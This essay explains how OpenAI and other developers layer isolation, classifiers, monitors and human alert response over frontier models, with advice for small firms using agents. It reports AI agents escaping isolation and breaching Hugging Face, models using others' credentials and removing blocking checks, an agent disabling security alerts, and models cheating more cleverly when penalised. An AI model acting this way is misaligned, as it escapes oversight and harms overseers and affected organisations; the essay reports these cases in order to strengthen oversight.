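OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes four layers of protection. Alignment training teaches the model to behave as its developers intend. Isolation limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. Blocking safeguards, such as classifiers, stop dangerous requests and actions. Monitoring looks for unusual behaviour so that people or software can intervene. The first three are engineering measures, while monitoring relies on both software and people.

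The emphasis on each layer changes as the model moves from research to release. The table is based on 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's account.

| Stage | Use of the model | Layers that carry most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' everyday work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
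| Release | Use by the public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. The models have not finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually. Experiments can also be larger than ordinary use, such as one in which 10,000 agents worked on a single mathematical problem. OpenAI therefore places a restricted environment inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and puts a network boundary around the whole cluster. It regularly has groups of its strongest models try to escape. After the escape in September, it added blocks in two independent layers, so one wrong setting is less likely to open both.

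Internal use removes much of that isolation, because the model can now reach the internet, employees' messages and OpenAI's source code. Before internal use begins, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitorability, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. It also installs the same misuse classifiers it uses for the public. When employees use its coding tool, another program normally checks risky actions and refers them back to the employee.

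After release, OpenAI also uses software and human reviewers to look for deliberate misuse across several accounts, which can reveal a pattern that a filter would miss in a single request. It offers its strongest cyber and biology tools only to vetted users. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers before release and re-examines alerts from internal use.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model and its safeguards must undergo a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each of the three stages, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The company's leadership can reject the group's advice.

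The review before internal use may be the most important of these. It lets OpenAI rely more on alignment just as the model gains access to the systems that OpenAI uses to build and monitor its models. Paul Christiano, a member of the board committee, doubts that current methods can support that much trust. Speaking for himself and not the board, he argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, and that developers cannot yet count on any available fix. His committee can question a decision on such grounds, but under the framework the leadership still makes it.

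### From an automated flag to a human decision

OpenAI's monitors produce far more records than people could read, so software has to choose which cases deserve attention. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system that works roughly as follows:

1. Probes screen the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, at the price of many false alarms.
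2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating model goes through the longer history. For sensitive work, another check compares the agent's records with network logs.
3. The system alerts members of the security and training teams. High-priority alerts typically reach them within 15 minutes.
4. The responders examine the evidence and decide whether to stop the work. Some critical alerts pause it automatically.

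OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes pass as harmless. This catches few of the cases the probes miss, but it can reveal a kind of case they keep missing. If the probes miss 20 episodes of the same new kind, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Frontier reinforcement learning runs and employees' coding sessions go straight to the reviewing model.

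To avoid teaching models to hide misconduct, OpenAI does not let the monitors' findings change the reward during training.

OpenAI set response-time targets for human oversight in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of concern. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the work if they cannot. Even if everyone met these targets, an agent could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, so its isolation has to limit what it can do in that time. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing that the monitored models use.

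The escape on 20 September tested these targets. A person was reviewing the alert within about 18 minutes, but 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the work. If the August rule applied to this alert, the response exceeded the 30-minute limit by about two hours. Detection took at most 15 of the roughly 168 minutes, so faster detection would have saved little time.

OpenAI has since built a central system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research models stop too. Control Room would help if the delay in September came from the technical steps needed to stop the run. If staff spent most of the time deciding whether to stop it, they also need a clearer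 rule or an automatic pause.

### What the replay of the Hugging Face incident showed

OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from July with its new monitors running. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. Even with September's delay of two and a half hours, staff would have had more than 27 hours before the breach.

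This test is useful, but OpenAI ran it after learning what had happened and strengthening the monitors in response. The recorded agents also could not change their behaviour to avoid the new monitors. Nobody has published an independent check of the result.

The replay could not test the human response either, which is what failed after the alert in June. OpenAI also acknowledges that its monitors for this kind of misbehaviour were not active during the original tests, so some of the improvement may come from switching monitors on rather than from having better monitors.

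September's escape is stronger evidence of detection because it was a live case that OpenAI had not chosen in advance. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists simulated attacks, audits of current activity and red-teaming among its tests of the system. Those are better ways to check whether the monitors work on behaviour unlike July's.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute

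Anthropic and Google DeepMind also combine technical tests with human judgement. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Google DeepMind uses automated tests and specialist teams who attack its models by hand. In its documents for the Gemini models, Google DeepMind reports content safety separately from advanced capabilities. This is sensible because a model that never insults anyone could still help with a cyberattack.

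Anthropic published recommendations for safety tests in November 2026. It recommends judging whole conversations, since a model may refuse a request at first and comply after several more questions. Under its own method, a model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. Anthropic also recommends involving specialists such as biologists and psychologists, counting needless refusals as well as harmful answers, and monitoring high-risk tests in real time. Real-time monitoring would have helped in Anthropic's own incidents, which it discovered from old transcripts.

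| Developer | Technical part | Human part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Isolation, classifiers and staged monitoring | Reviews between stages; staff who respond to alerts |
| Anthropic | Classifiers, internal inspection and tests of whole conversations | Risk reports, specialist judgement and embedded evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | Automated tests of content safety and capabilities | Specialist red teams |

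The table compares the practices the two companies have described and doesn't show how well they carry them out. Kumari explains how they test their models but not who can refuse a release, so their organisational measures are hard to compare, although METR counts both companies among the twelve with published safety policies.

There is no settled standard for judging them either. In October 2026 AISI published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need, and said it would work with industry and others to develop them, which suggests that best practice is still unfinished. AISI has also begun testing AI companies' internal monitors by trying to defeat them, which could give decision-makers evidence that does not come from the developer. AISI had to improve its own test environments too, and in October it described the security changes and the work that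 remained.

### Objections to safety cases and monitoring

The people who write a safety case usually want it approved. They can choose favourable tests, describe a promised measure as already in place, or leave out the failure that worries them most. OpenAI responds that outside assessments complement its safety cases. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, wrote on X that assessors receive deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging key safety claims, according to Boise State Public Radio. But OpenAI controls much of that access, so it influences which claims the assessors can check.

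A structured case at least gives critics something specific to attack. In the worked example, a sceptic can ask who reads the flags on Sunday without having to show that the whole release is dangerous. A company could also pay a second team to write the case against release and give both documents to the decision-maker. This would cost more, but it would reduce the decision-maker's dependence on people who benefit from approval.

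Approval can also remain in place after the evidence for it has become outdated. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may be insufficient for the next. A test that looked realistic to an older model may look artificial to a newer one. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Such tests can therefore help a developer choose the safer of two models, but they may not show how often the chosen model will misbehave, which a safety case must establish.

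OpenAI tries to keep its evidence current by tracking warnings throughout training, giving different models the same real conversations to continue, and using AI agents to search for new failures. Those agents have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. These methods are useful only if someone reopens the safety case when the results change. The case should therefore name the events that end its approval, such as a new model version, access to a new tool or a successful attack.

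The objection to alerts is that busy staff may not read them. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and its probes flag 5 per cent, or 50,000. If each flag took half an hour to review, people would need 25,000 hours for one day's flags. Suppose the flagged actions go first to the reviewing model, along with a random 5 per cent of the rest, for a total of 97,500. If that model passes on 1 per cent, and the investigating model passes on 2 per cent of those, people receive about 20 alerts and need about 10 hours to review them. These figures are invented, but they show why a large developer needs several automated steps.

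Each step can also discard a real incident. If each of the three steps passes on 90 per cent of the real incidents it receives, only 73 per cent reach a person (0.9³). Anthropic warns that an AI judge reviewing answers may rate an otherwise harmful answer as safe because it contains a warning. People therefore need to check the alerts and a sample of the cases that the software dismissed.

An agent can even interfere with the alerts by accident. OpenAI disclosed a case in which an employee told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the company's chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them. The best protection against an unread or missing alert is to make the safe outcome automatic, as Control Room does when it fails. OpenAI could do the same with its 30-minute limit, so that work stops unless someone clears the alert. False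 alarms would then delay research, but the company would notice the delays and have a reason to reduce false alarms.

### What can a firm that only uses other companies' models do?

A small firm can control what a frontier model has access to, even though it cannot retrain the model or inspect its activations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require organisations that deploy AI, as well as developers, to secure the systems they control. Setting the model's permissions is usually the cheapest way for a small firm to start.

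Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer complaints and issue refunds. To guard against large single mistakes, the shop can require an employee to approve any refund above £50. It can also set a daily limit of £2,000 in its payment software, which protects it while staff are away. If the agent starts paying false claims on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday morning, the limit applies on four calendar days, so the loss cannot exceed £8,000 plus anything an employee approved.

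The firm can also switch on monitoring from its provider, but it should check who will respond. When OpenAI monitors outside customers, it does not routinely send flagged cases to its own human reviewers. Where the service supports it, the system can pause a conversation and ask the user to review it, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

Anthropic offers a similar service in public beta. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that automated systems analyse conversations in storage that the customer controls. They look for patterns across many requests, including signs of agents going beyond what their users intended. Each detection produces an alert for security staff, which Anthropic calls a "Safety Case", though it is not a safety case in the sense used above. Neither Anthropic's staff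 nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations. This protects the customer's privacy but leaves the customer's own employees to investigate.

A firm that switches on these alerts therefore needs a named person to receive them and a deputy for holidays, both allowed to turn the agent off without asking a manager. If it cannot staff this, it should choose automatic pauses where they are available and give the agent fewer permissions. The firm should also repeat a few of its own tests whenever the provider changes the model, because the provider's tests will not cover the firm's refund rules or customer records.

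A shop that uses an AI agent can write a one-page safety case stating the largest loss it is willing to accept, the limits in the payment software, the name of the person on call and the date of the last test. The owner can then decide whether to keep using the agent, and check within a few minutes whether the page is still accurate.
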